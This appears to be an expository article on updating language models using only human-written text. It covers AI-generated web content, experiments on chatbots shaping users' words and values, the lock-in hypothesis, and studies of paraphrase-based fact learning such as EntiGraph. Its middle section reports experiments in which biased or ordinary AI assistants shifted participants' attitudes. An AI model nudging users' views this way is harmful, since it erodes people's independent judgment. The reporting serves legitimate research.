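# Machine paraphrasing in language-model updates restricted to human-written text

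## What a human-text-only update is meant to keep out

A human-text-only update brings a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, up to date using only text that people wrote. A model's knowledge of the world comes from the text it was trained on, so it becomes outdated unless developers update it. The web is the obvious source of new text, but it now contains a great deal of writing by earlier models. Some proposals would exclude that writing so that it does not shape the new version's knowledge and values.

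A model learns a new fact reliably only after training on many different wordings of it, and developers usually have another model write those wordings. A developer who collects only human-written sources could therefore still end up training mostly on machine-written text. Whether that matters depends on why the update was restricted to human-written text.

### Training, cutoffs and updates

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network goes through a very large body of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nobody enters facts by hand. If the text repeatedly continues "the capital of France is" with "Paris", the weights come to favor "Paris", and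 the model's knowledge of this fact is only that tendency. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers, which turns the text predictor into an assistant.

A language model learns nothing new once training stops and its weights are fixed. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually clear example, a model of 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of pre-1913 text, heavily filtered to remove anything later. Its knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no training text, is 1913. The paper also introduces a benchmark of 2,344 historical events, built partly to check that no later knowledge had leaked in.

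Retrieval gives a model information from after its training cutoff without changing its weights. A search system finds documents relevant to a question and places them in the model's input, and the model doesn't retain them afterwards. A knowledge update changes the weights through further training on newer information, usually by continued pretraining, which means more next-word prediction on new documents. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this method to make models of past centuries. They continued pretraining Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, separately on the writing of each century from the 13th to the 21st. They then fine-tuned each version to follow instructions, using conversations they had picked to be timeless and neutral about values.

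### How model output gets back into training text

A human-provenance rule allows an update to use only text that someone has verified as written by people. The plainest reason to want one is the amount of machine-written text on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors over 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detectors' known errors. They estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or revised, up from near zero before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Using only heavily linked domains would reduce the problem but not remove it, since the figure was still 11.6 percent on the most heavily linked domains, compared with 27.5 percent on the least linked.

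Anyone who trains a model on a fresh web crawl trains it partly on the output of older models. A rule that admits only human-written text blocks that route if the verification works. It does much less to block an indirect one, in which people read what models write, pick up the wording or the opinions, and then write the text that the next model trains on.

There is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT has influenced people's wording. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarizes a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. The use of words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after its release. The study attributed the rise to ChatGPT by comparing it with a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT.

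Some of those speakers may have been reading out scripts that ChatGPT drafted. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, tried to avoid this by using only unscripted conversation. They analysed 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly on science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from after. Use of twenty AI-associated words rose by a little under a quarter on a weighted average, while use of their synonyms barely changed. But although "surpass" more than doubled, "delve" rose by an amount that chance could explain, and "realm", supposedly a typical chatbot word, fell. The researchers leave the cause open, partly because many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT existed. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) finds a similar contrast in news writing, where AI-associated words became more common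 and matched ordinary words did not. In written news, though, it is hard to tell a journalist who has picked up a word from one who let a model draft the paragraph.

The concern is AI's influence on people's opinions, rather than on their use of words such as "surpass". *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two controlled experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which people wrote about contested issues while an assistant offered autocomplete suggestions slanted toward one side. The attitudes they expressed afterwards had moved toward that side. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, in which the information scientist Mor Naaman says that few people realize a chatbot is pushing them.

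Those experiments used a rigged assistant. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with assistants that nobody had rigged. Each of 200 US adults worked through three real dilemmas that strangers had posted online, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner would rather not live. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. The first and third rounds involved no AI. In the second, 150 participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under a prompt that told the model to help them think, barred it from recommending anything and named no values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma.

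The outcome was a score for personal focus (ambition, independence, enjoyment) relative to social focus (tradition, security, concern for others), based on answers on a six-point scale. Compared with the readers, the people who had talked to a model moved toward personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), depending on the model. This small-to-medium effect is about the size found in experiments designed to change people's values. By the third round, the effect had disappeared, and the remaining differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08 and were not statistically significant.

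The control group also read AI text, so the experiment measures what conversation adds to reading and provides little evidence about how using AI compares with not using it. Conversation also took nearly four minutes longer, so part of the effect could come from extra time spent thinking.

The more telling result for training data is that participants' advice resembled their chatbot's messages even though the editor blocked pasting and they typed every word. The advice shared more vocabulary with those messages than with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma, by 5 to 7 percentage points, and it was also closer in meaning. Any ordinary provenance check would pass all of it as human-written. The shift in values faded within the session, but a text written and published before then would remain. Rahman and colleagues did not score which way the advice leaned, so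 it is unknown whether such texts carry the shift. They found no sign that participants' advice was growing more alike.

### Whether a view can entrench itself

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a nudge in one direction becomes a feedback loop. In their account, models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with apparent authority, and then learn the reinforced beliefs, until a population settles on a false belief that contrary evidence can hardly change.

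The mathematical model has N agents, one AI adviser and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes noisy measurements. At every step the adviser pools the people's current beliefs, giving each a trust weight λ₁, and announces the result. Each person then updates their own belief, giving the announcement a trust weight λ₂. People treat the announcement as independent evidence even though it already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. Their inflated confidence then enters the adviser's next announcement, and the cycle repeats. The group finds the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and misses it with probability one if the product is greater than 1.

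With 100 people and one adviser, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to cross that line. That is a low threshold, but perhaps not as low as it looks. The researchers note that people tend to trust a source less as the crowd behind it grows, and that fact-checking also works against crossing the line. They also ran a simulation in which 100 agents consulted an adviser and ended up bunched at one extreme or the other. This is weak evidence about people, because GPT-4.1-Nano played both the adviser and the agents, and the agents were told how far to trust the adviser.

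The real-world test uses WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a third-party site. Qiu and colleagues reasoned that if the loop exists, the variety of ideas in people's own messages should start falling faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by the size of the smallest branch containing two concepts drawn at random. The main analysis kept only the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in the slope of a trend at a known date. This method relies on most other influences changing smoothly, so that a sharp bend can be attributed to what happened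 on that date.

The slope of the main diversity measure fell at all three version switches in the data, but the other results are less consistent. Over the full year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, controlling for user, language, date and other factors, all six measures showed some loss of diversity after version changes. Only two of these losses were statistically significant, and the main measure's (p = 0.07) was not among them.

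This is only suggestive evidence of a causal effect. Qiu and colleagues call it early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occur. A new version has new abilities, a new manner and new refusals as well as newer human data. Any of these could change what people type from the day of the switch, and we can't tell from a kink in the trend which one did. The range of ideas in people's messages is also not the same as the range of their beliefs, and it doesn't measure false beliefs. Randomized trials would give better evidence, and AI companies are in the best position to run them.

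Restricting updates to human-written text is a precaution. Models subtly influence the people who use them, but whether that influence accumulates across generations of models is an open question.

### The cost of staying with old text

The simplest precaution would be to stop updating and keep a model whose training text predates chatbots, but models trained only on historical writing show that such a model would also keep the views of its period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, reports that such a model "reproduces the period's prejudices along with its language". Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", the smaller of two models produced the stock hostile figure of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. That prompt had named the topic, however, and the larger model wrote a birth notice after a neutral news opener.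 *Lüshi-1840* (2026) similarly warns that the output of a classical Chinese model carries its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

A model frozen in 2022 would be much less out of date, but it would also fall a little further behind each year. In the ProgressGym project, Qiu and colleagues treat keeping up with changing values as the minimum for a well-behaved model, though they add that merely keeping up still tends to reinforce the status quo. Small updates from recent human writing are meant to bring in new facts and changed attitudes while leaving machine text out.

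ProgressGym also suggests that these updates may have a limited effect. Its historical models were made by continuing to pretrain modern models on old books, and the researchers concede that they reflect the values of their centuries only to a limited extent. Much of the modern outlook apparently remained. A small update may well add facts more easily than it changes values.

### What "human-written" can demand

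A requirement that text be "human-written" can apply to its wording, its claims or what influenced it, and a text can easily meet one of these conditions but fail another.

A demand for human wording requires that a person chose the words. The count by Visokay and colleagues roughly follows this standard, since it groups pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished with pages that no person wrote. Anyone writing a rule on AI-edited text has to decide whether to do the same. A demand for human claims is looser, since it requires only that a person made the claims, even if a machine phrased them.

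Freedom from model influence is much harder to secure. The advice in the experiment on value priorities has human wording and human claims, but a model still influenced it. Anderson and colleagues use the term "human-authorship indeterminacy" to mean that, for more and more texts, nobody can tell whether a person wrote them. It is even harder to trace a model's influence on a person who did write the text. Excluding all model influence would rule out almost everything written since chatbots became common, so the update would again rely on old text and old values. A more workable requirement is that the update add no model influence beyond what is already in the human sources.

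Suppose a local reporter writes that the council voted 5–4 to close a library, and a developer uses a language model (the rewriter) to paraphrase her sentence twenty ways. The wording is no longer human. Her claims survive if every version keeps the vote, the margin and the library, but a version that calls the closure "controversial" adds a claim she didn't make. It is harder to tell whether the rewriter influences the updated model. Even if all twenty versions are faithful, the rewriter selected them from the many ways of putting her sentence, and the updated model trains on that selection.

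## Why one statement of a fact is not enough

The developer in that example could skip the rewriter and train on the reporter's own sentence twenty times. The model would probably learn to complete "The council voted 5–4 to" with "close the library". But if someone later asked which public building the town was losing, the model could easily get it wrong. Repeating a sentence teaches a model to reproduce it, but that isn't enough for the model to answer questions about the fact.

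### What a model learns from one biography

This is hard to study in an ordinary chatbot because its training text may already contain the researcher's question. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) therefore invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch only on their biographies.

Each biography had six sentences, giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, in that order. A program wrote them by picking one of about fifty templates for each sentence and filling in the details. Anya Briar Forger, for example, comes from Princeton, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. After training a model on all the biographies, the researchers fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, which taught it the format. They then tested it with questions about the other half,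 for whom it had seen only the biographies.

A model trained on one biography per person could recite the biographies, predicting the first token of each detail with more than 99 percent accuracy. But its closed-book accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly without the source document in its input, was only 9.7 percent. A model more than five times as large also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

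Allen-Zhu and Li then kept the model and the training settings the same and varied the biographies:

| Training text for each person | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|
| One biography, standard order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five biographies, different wording, standard order | 41% |
| Five biographies, same wording, shuffled each time | 70% |
| Five biographies, different wording, shuffled each time | 96.6% |

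Shuffling the same six sentences five times helped more than rewording them five times. Shuffling them once made results slightly worse, so the benefit comes from training on one person's details in several orders.

To find out why, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from the model's internal activity. They applied it partway through a biography to see which later details it could already predict. In the model trained on single biographies, the probe predicted a person's employer with only about 2 percent accuracy until the last token before the company's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100 percent. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies, it could predict all six details almost perfectly before any of them had appeared.

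This probably happens because training on next-token prediction reinforces any clue that leads to the right token. When the facts always come in the same order, Anya's birth date, university and major appear before her employer, and together they identify her as well as her name does. The model learns to link Meta Platforms to that combination, so a question that contains only her name lacks most of the clues the model learned to use. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, were a partial exception, with 33 percent of answers correct.

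Shuffling removes the shortcut because any detail may come first. The shortcut returned when the researchers shuffled the biographies but always kept the birth date somewhere before the birth city. The probe then predicted the city much better once the date had appeared.

### Rewording some facts helps with others

A developer may not have to reword everything. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 invented people, called celebrities, and gave each five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original people, the "minority", still had one each. The researchers trained a model on both groups together and fine-tuned it on questions about celebrities only. Its accuracy on questions about the minority rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although the minority's biographies had not changed. When Meta's Llama model wrote more natural biographies in place of the templates, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 76.3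 percent.

The extra text had to resemble the facts being tested, though. When the researchers replaced the celebrity biographies with general text from books and Wikipedia, the model's English improved but it still couldn't answer the questions. Adding questions to the original training could partly substitute for the celebrity biographies. When that training included questions about half the people, the model answered questions about the other half with 86.6 percent accuracy, even with only one biography per person.

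In these experiments the model learned everything at once, but in a knowledge update it learns the new facts after the rest of its training. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model in two stages. They first taught one copy the capitals of invented countries in five forms, including a question, a line of dialogue and an instruction, and taught the other the same capitals in plain statements only. They then taught both copies a new set of capitals using identical plain statements.

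Both copies could complete "The capital of X is". The researchers also prompted them with a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen in training. The copy with earlier training on five forms gave the right capital 97.7 percent of the time. The other copy never did, even after training four times longer on the new statements. The earlier training mostly taught a way of answering, because it helped even when it paired countries with the wrong capitals (63.9 percent) or covered currencies instead of capitals (90.0 percent).

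The kind of variety also mattered. When only 5 percent of the facts had extra forms, accuracy on the list entry was 38.1 percent if those forms were questions and other requests, and 0.3 percent if they were reworded statements.

This is encouraging for a rule that allows only human-written text, since a developer could teach the question forms with old human-written text and state the new facts plainly. But the main experiments used a model with 410 million weights and very regular facts. Better-trained models start with some of this ability. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a somewhat larger model, could already answer about 60 percent of the list entries after training on plain statements. If models lacked only experience with question forms, a modern chatbot, which has seen an enormous number of questions, should learn new facts easily from ordinary articles.

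### Facts that work in only one direction

Even a large model trained on many paraphrases of a fact can fail when a question reverses the order in which the fact was stated. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. A model that learns "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be able to say who Tereshkova was but not name the first woman in space. In general, training on "A is B" doesn't enable a model to answer questions that start from B.

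"The Reversal Curse" tested whether a model trained on a fact in one order could recall it in the other, by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the name and the description in the same order. Some facts put the description first, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. For these, the largest model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when prompted with the name. For facts with the name first, it was right 50.0 percent of the time in the trained order and never in reverse, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

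Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is how training adjusts the weights. A weight update that makes "Uriah Hawthorne" more probable after "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is" need not make the title more probable after the name. The problem disappears when the original sentence is in the model's input, so retrieval avoids it.

The same thing seems to happen with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text and its developer may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama models without that sort of fine-tuning were also much better at naming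 the parent than the celebrity.

Useful restatements therefore have to vary the direction in which a fact is stated as well as the wording. A program can supply some of this variety. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed word order, keeping names intact, and performance on reversed questions improved greatly.

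### Teaching a model the news

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tried something closer to a real knowledge update. They took three models of about 7 billion weights and continued their pretraining on Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' cutoffs. They trained one version of each model on the unmodified passages and another with ten GPT-4 paraphrases of each passage. They then tested the models on 910 multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would give 25 percent.

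| Model | Before the update | Original passages | With paraphrases | Retrieval, no update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Training on the original passages helped two of the models a little and made Llama 2 worse. Paraphrases helped all three, and accuracy rose each time more were added. The researchers hypothesized that a model learns new knowledge only if the training text repeats it "in numerous ways". Retrieval did far better than either kind of training, but it had an advantage here because GPT-4 had written each question from a passage that the search system could find.

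The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because ten paraphrases also add much more text to each pass through the data. The paraphrases also weren't all different, even though GPT-4 was told to vary them as much as possible. In a published example about the International Emmy Awards, two of the three are identical.

It is also unclear how many paraphrases are enough. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), a Llama model's accuracy on facts about companies began to level off at around three paraphrases per fact. That method rewords single facts. A Wikipedia passage may well need more paraphrases because it contains many facts in a fixed order.

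Paraphrasing can have no advantage over repetition, depending on how the developer trains the model. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, studied how models learn from 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They varied the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes before its weights are adjusted, and filled the rest of each batch with general text. In small batches, models with at least 7 billion weights learned more from nine paraphrases than from the original alone. Performance rose for about 20 exposures when the original was repeated, then fell sharply, but it rose for about 40 with paraphrases. In large batches, repetition worked about as well as paraphrasing and sometimes better.

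Lee and colleagues think that paraphrases mainly protect the model from overfitting, or fitting the exact text too closely, and that a large amount of general text in each batch gives the same protection. This could explain why earlier experiments on paraphrasing had conflicting results.

Training on different explanations of the same material helped even with large batches. The researchers had a model turn each document into a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They compared training texts of equal total length, using a model with 7 billion weights and a batch size of 1,024. On questions about facts stated in the documents, accuracy was 37.2 percent after training on the originals and 37.5 percent with paraphrases, but 42.3 percent after training only on the new explanations. On questions that required an inference, the figures were 42.1, 41.7 and 50.9 percent,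 respectively.

The model trained only on explanations was better at answering questions about the documents but worse at completing statements taken from them. Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography models showed the opposite pattern. They could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered almost no questions about them.

### Twenty facts, one after another

Developers would need to update a model repeatedly, so it also has to retain new facts through later updates. In the Base Labs study *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this by writing 20 invented facts, one at a time, into Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. They added each fact to a model that the earlier ones had already changed.

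The researchers compared two kinds of training text. "Repeated statement" training repeated the same fact in two fixed formats. "Varied example" training used 24 different examples that reworded the fact, asked and answered questions about it, gave a consequence of it in some situation, or contrasted it with the common belief it contradicts.

One of their invented facts was "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." They tested a fact like this with several kinds of question:

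- A recall question asks how Zorvathine behaves at different temperatures, and a paraphrase question asks what happens to it below −10 °C. Restating the fact answers both.
- An application question asks how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid. The right answer is to cool it, where a model relying on what it knows of other metals would heat it.
- A composition question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The model has to combine the new fact with its existing knowledge that liquid nitrogen is extremely cold, and conclude that the vessel would melt.
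- A counterfactual question asks how Zorvathine differs from an ordinary metal when it cools.

Suppose the model answers the question about the vessel by stating that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. This is true but leaves out what happens to the vessel, so it counts as correct under the researchers' lenient grading but not under their strict grading. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model can state a fact but fails to use it.

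The lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one after training on repeated statements, and 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. The pattern held for both model sizes, and in the smaller model it held whether the researchers adjusted all the weights or trained a small add-on.

The researchers tested whether the model that saw repeated statements just needed more training by training it for 192 steps instead of 24. Its accuracy on recall and paraphrase questions stayed high, but its accuracy on application, composition and counterfactual questions did not consistently improve.

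Most of the benefit came from variety in how the text presented the fact. Some of the varied examples also spelled out consequences of the fact, which could have given away the answers, so the researchers trained for the same 192 steps on 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. The gap still shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

The difference was even larger over the whole series. After the twentieth fact, the smaller model trained on repeated statements correctly answered only 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen, by the strict standard. When trained on varied examples, it answered 46 percent correctly. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9 and 36.8 percent.

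The model retained an old fact better when the training text for later facts was varied. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. When the ten were taught through repeated statements, accuracy on the original fact was 9.0 percent if the model had learned it by repetition and 7.8 percent if it had learned it from varied examples. When the ten were taught through varied examples, the figures were 47.8 and 44.2 percent. A developer who uses varied examples for one update could therefore lose most of the benefit by using repeated statements for the next.

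The repetition-trained model retained traces of the facts it had lost. When it failed every question about a fact, the original statement typically kept 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained in training. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. Repetition seems to have taught the model to produce the latest statement almost regardless of the question.

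The researchers also tried distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's predictions. Here the teacher was the same model as it stood before the new fact, with the fact placed in its input. The student had to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the fact. All three versions used the prompts from the 24 varied examples:

- When the student trained on answers that the teacher had written in advance, accuracy on earlier facts after twenty writes was 13 percent.
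- When the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied its own predictions for each next token, accuracy was 27 percent. This version gave most weight to the tokens the teacher considered probable.
- A version that gave most weight to the tokens the student considered probable reached 31 percent.

All three were well below the 46 percent from training directly on the varied examples. Distillation used only the prompts from those examples and replaced their answers with ones Qwen wrote. The original answers may therefore have mattered as well as the prompts, but the training method also changed, so this comparison can't show whether they did.

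Some of the advantage of varied examples may come from smaller weight changes, since repeated statements changed the weights more and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. The results also may not carry over to ordinary news, because the invented facts mostly contradict what the model has already learned and ordinary news doesn't. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on a set of general tasks fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent over the twenty writes.

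Each write used only training text about the new fact. A developer would normally add replay data, which is general text that helps a model keep its earlier abilities. Lee and colleagues' findings about large batches suggest that replay data might reduce the harm from repetition, so the 1 percent figure could be too pessimistic for a real update.

### Who wrote the different wordings

These experiments show fairly convincingly that variety helps a model use a new fact, and that more repetition often can't replace it. They don't show that a machine has to write the varied versions. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the varied examples in the Base Labs study, along with the facts and the test questions, and GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases for Ovadia and colleagues. Neither team compared the model's text with human-written versions, so both may have used a model only because it was convenient.

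Some of the results did not require a model to rewrite the text. Allen-Zhu and Li reached 70 percent accuracy by shuffling sentences, which a few lines of code can do without adding any words. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment with human-written explanations from the web, and the advantage of explanations over paraphrases again grew with model size. That test covered only two documents, and Lee and colleagues call it "suggestive rather than conclusive".

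The rewriter's own knowledge also seems to matter little. Lee and colleagues had eleven model setups write the explanations, and the updated model's factual accuracy stayed between 38.5 and 40.5 percent. The best result came from the rewriter that knew least about the subjects. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend small models for rewriting, because a rewriter doesn't need to know the facts beforehand. This suggests that the benefit comes from presenting the source's content in new ways, which people can also do.

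Changing the training task instead of the text might also work, but training a model to restore hidden words does not always work. Allen-Zhu and Li tried this with a different type of model, which reads text in both directions at once, and it still failed on most kinds of detail no matter how much they varied the biographies.

In practice, some facts have too few human-written accounts. People write thousands of accounts of a major election, with different wording, order and explanations, but the vote to close the library may have produced only one article. Having people write 24 examples of every such fact would take a lot of work.

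## How a small human corpus is turned into a large synthetic one

Developers give the source documents to a rewriting model. In early methods, the model only rephrased them. In newer ones, it also explains how things in a document relate, or writes study notes or questions. The newer methods teach the model being trained much more than rephrasing does, but they typically generate a hundred or more tokens for every token of the source.

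### Rephrasing the source

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) used Mistral-7B, a fairly small chat model, to rephrase text from C4, a large scrape of the web. The model wrote in four styles: language simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. It was given at most 300 tokens at a time because it often lost information from longer passages. The researchers then trained new models on equal parts original and rephrased text, keeping the originals so the models could still handle typos and messy text. This method, which they call WRAP, made pretraining about three times faster.

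Maini and colleagues argue that the rewriter supplies only the style and the information comes from the source, so they thought a small rewriter would be enough. To check that the rewriter wasn't adding its own knowledge, they compared 1,000 originals with their rephrasings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The rephrasings were closer to their originals than the first half of a web page was to the whole page.

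That check would catch a paraphrase that changed the subject. It would probably miss one that added the word "controversial" to a sentence about a library's closure, because one extra word barely changes an embedding.

One result from Maini and colleagues seems to conflict with the claim about style. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully where people often hold misconceptions, models trained on the original web text scored about 34 percent and a model trained only on rephrasings scored 44.0 percent. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriter may have corrected misconceptions, which would mean it changed the claims as well as the wording.

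The format of the text may be a better explanation. In a smaller run, a model trained on question-and-answer rephrasings scored 43.0 percent on the same test, and one trained on Wikipedia-style rephrasings scored 36.3 percent, although the same kind of rewriter could have corrected misconceptions in either format. But Maini and colleagues clearly expect that rewriters can pass on more than style. They describe synthetic data as a way to build attributes such as fairness into a model, and so as another way of aligning it with human values. A developer who restricts an update to human-written text is trying to keep out this sort of influence.

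### EntiGraph: writing about every combination

C4 contains about 170 billion tokens, so even one rephrasing of each page produces a very varied collection. A knowledge update may have only a few hundred documents, so the rewriter has to rephrase each one many times. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) found in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* that repeated rephrasing soon stops adding much. They developed EntiGraph, which gives the rewriter a different topic each time.

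EntiGraph first has the rewriter list the important entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. Then, for every pair and triple of entities, the rewriter receives the whole document again and writes an analysis of how those entities relate.

Suppose the article about the library yields four entities: the council, the library, the 5–4 vote and the town budget. They form six pairs and four triples, so the rewriter writes ten texts. One might be about the council and the budget, and another about the library, the vote and the budget. In general, n entities form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so a document with 20 entities would produce 190 texts about pairs and 1,140 about triples. The texts vary because each covers a different combination of entities, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the rewriter to keep producing new wordings.

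The developer then continues pretraining the model on these texts. Training on a large machine-written corpus made from a small set of documents is called synthetic continued pretraining.

Yang and colleagues tested EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark whose texts range from science fiction to journalism. They used GPT-4 Turbo to turn the documents' 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, 350 times as many. They trained Llama 3 8B on this text twice, along with some replay data, and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents. Each question included the names of the article and its author and had four possible answers.

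The model's closed-book accuracy rose from 39.49 percent before training to 56.22 percent after it. Training on the original documents instead made the model worse than before training, even though the researchers tuned the number of passes and the amount of replay data. They suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts may have damaged the model's general English. They also suggest that the documents stated each fact in too few ways, which leads to problems such as the reversal curse.

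Accuracy from plain rephrasing leveled off early. Yang and colleagues stopped generating rephrasings at 38 million tokens, when the method was already clearly behind, so the direct comparison covers only about the first twelfth of EntiGraph's range. EntiGraph's accuracy kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the text added about the same number of percentage points. Each doubling also required twice as many new tokens as the one before, and the last required more than 200 million.

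The model could also use what it had learned when a question didn't mention any article. After the researchers fine-tuned it to follow instructions, they asked it how dentistry in the United States had changed. It answered that cosmetic dentistry had grown, a theme of one of the 265 documents.

### How much came from GPT-4

GPT-4 is much more capable than Llama 3 8B, so some of the improvement might have come from GPT-4's earlier training rather than from the documents. Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 answered only 51.30 percent of the questions correctly without the documents, less than Llama 3 8B did after training. GPT-4's earlier training therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

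In his doctoral dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) writes that the team deliberately allowed distillation from a stronger model because they were studying how to learn from a small amount of data. He then tried to remove the stronger model with Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, in which a model learns to write new documents from the same corpus that the developer wants to learn from. The method finds pairs of similar documents, trains a model to write one document in each pair when given the other, and uses that model to produce more training text. This closed up to 60 percent of the gap between training repeatedly on a fixed set of documents and having unlimited new ones.

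That experiment involved pretraining on a very large corpus, and a few hundred news articles would probably be too few to train such a rewriter. A developer could perhaps train one on text written before chatbots existed, then use it to rewrite new articles. Its output would still be machine-written, but no existing chatbot would have influenced it.

### A model of what rewriting can add

Yang and colleagues also built a mathematical model to explain how rewriting could help without adding facts. In it, the source text contains V entities and states a direct relation for each ordered pair with probability p, independently of the other pairs. They assume that a language model memorizes every relation in its training text and infers no others. After training on the source alone, the language model has therefore memorized a share p of all possible relations.

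At each step, the rewriter picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of stated relations from the first to the second. Suppose an article states in one paragraph that the council closed the library, and in another that the library had the town's only public computers. A chain then runs from the council through the library to the computers. The rewriter writes out the relation between the first entity and every later entity in the chain, which here means the library and the computers. If there is no chain, it writes nothing.

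In this model, accuracy is the share of all ordered pairs whose relation the language model knows. After t steps of rewriting, it is approximately

Acc(t) ≈ p + C × [1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

Here C is the share of relations that rewriting can eventually add. These relations fall into groups, and μ(k) is the share of them in group k. A relation in group k appears at any one step with probability aₖ, so it is still missing after t steps with probability (1 − aₖ)ᵗ.

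Each of these terms shrinks exponentially, which is why Yang and colleagues call the formula a mixture of exponentials. Some shrink much faster than others. A relation between two closely linked entities appears often, because many longer chains pass through both of them, whereas a relation at the end of a long chain appears rarely. Accuracy therefore rises quickly at first, then more slowly, resembling logarithmic growth, and finally levels off.

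The ceiling, p + C, depends on how many pairs of entities are connected by a chain, and so on what a reader could deduce from the source. If each entity has an average of λ = pV outgoing relations, then C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)). Roughly, ρ is the probability that the chains from an entity soon end. The term 1 − ρ is squared because a connection can fail at either end.

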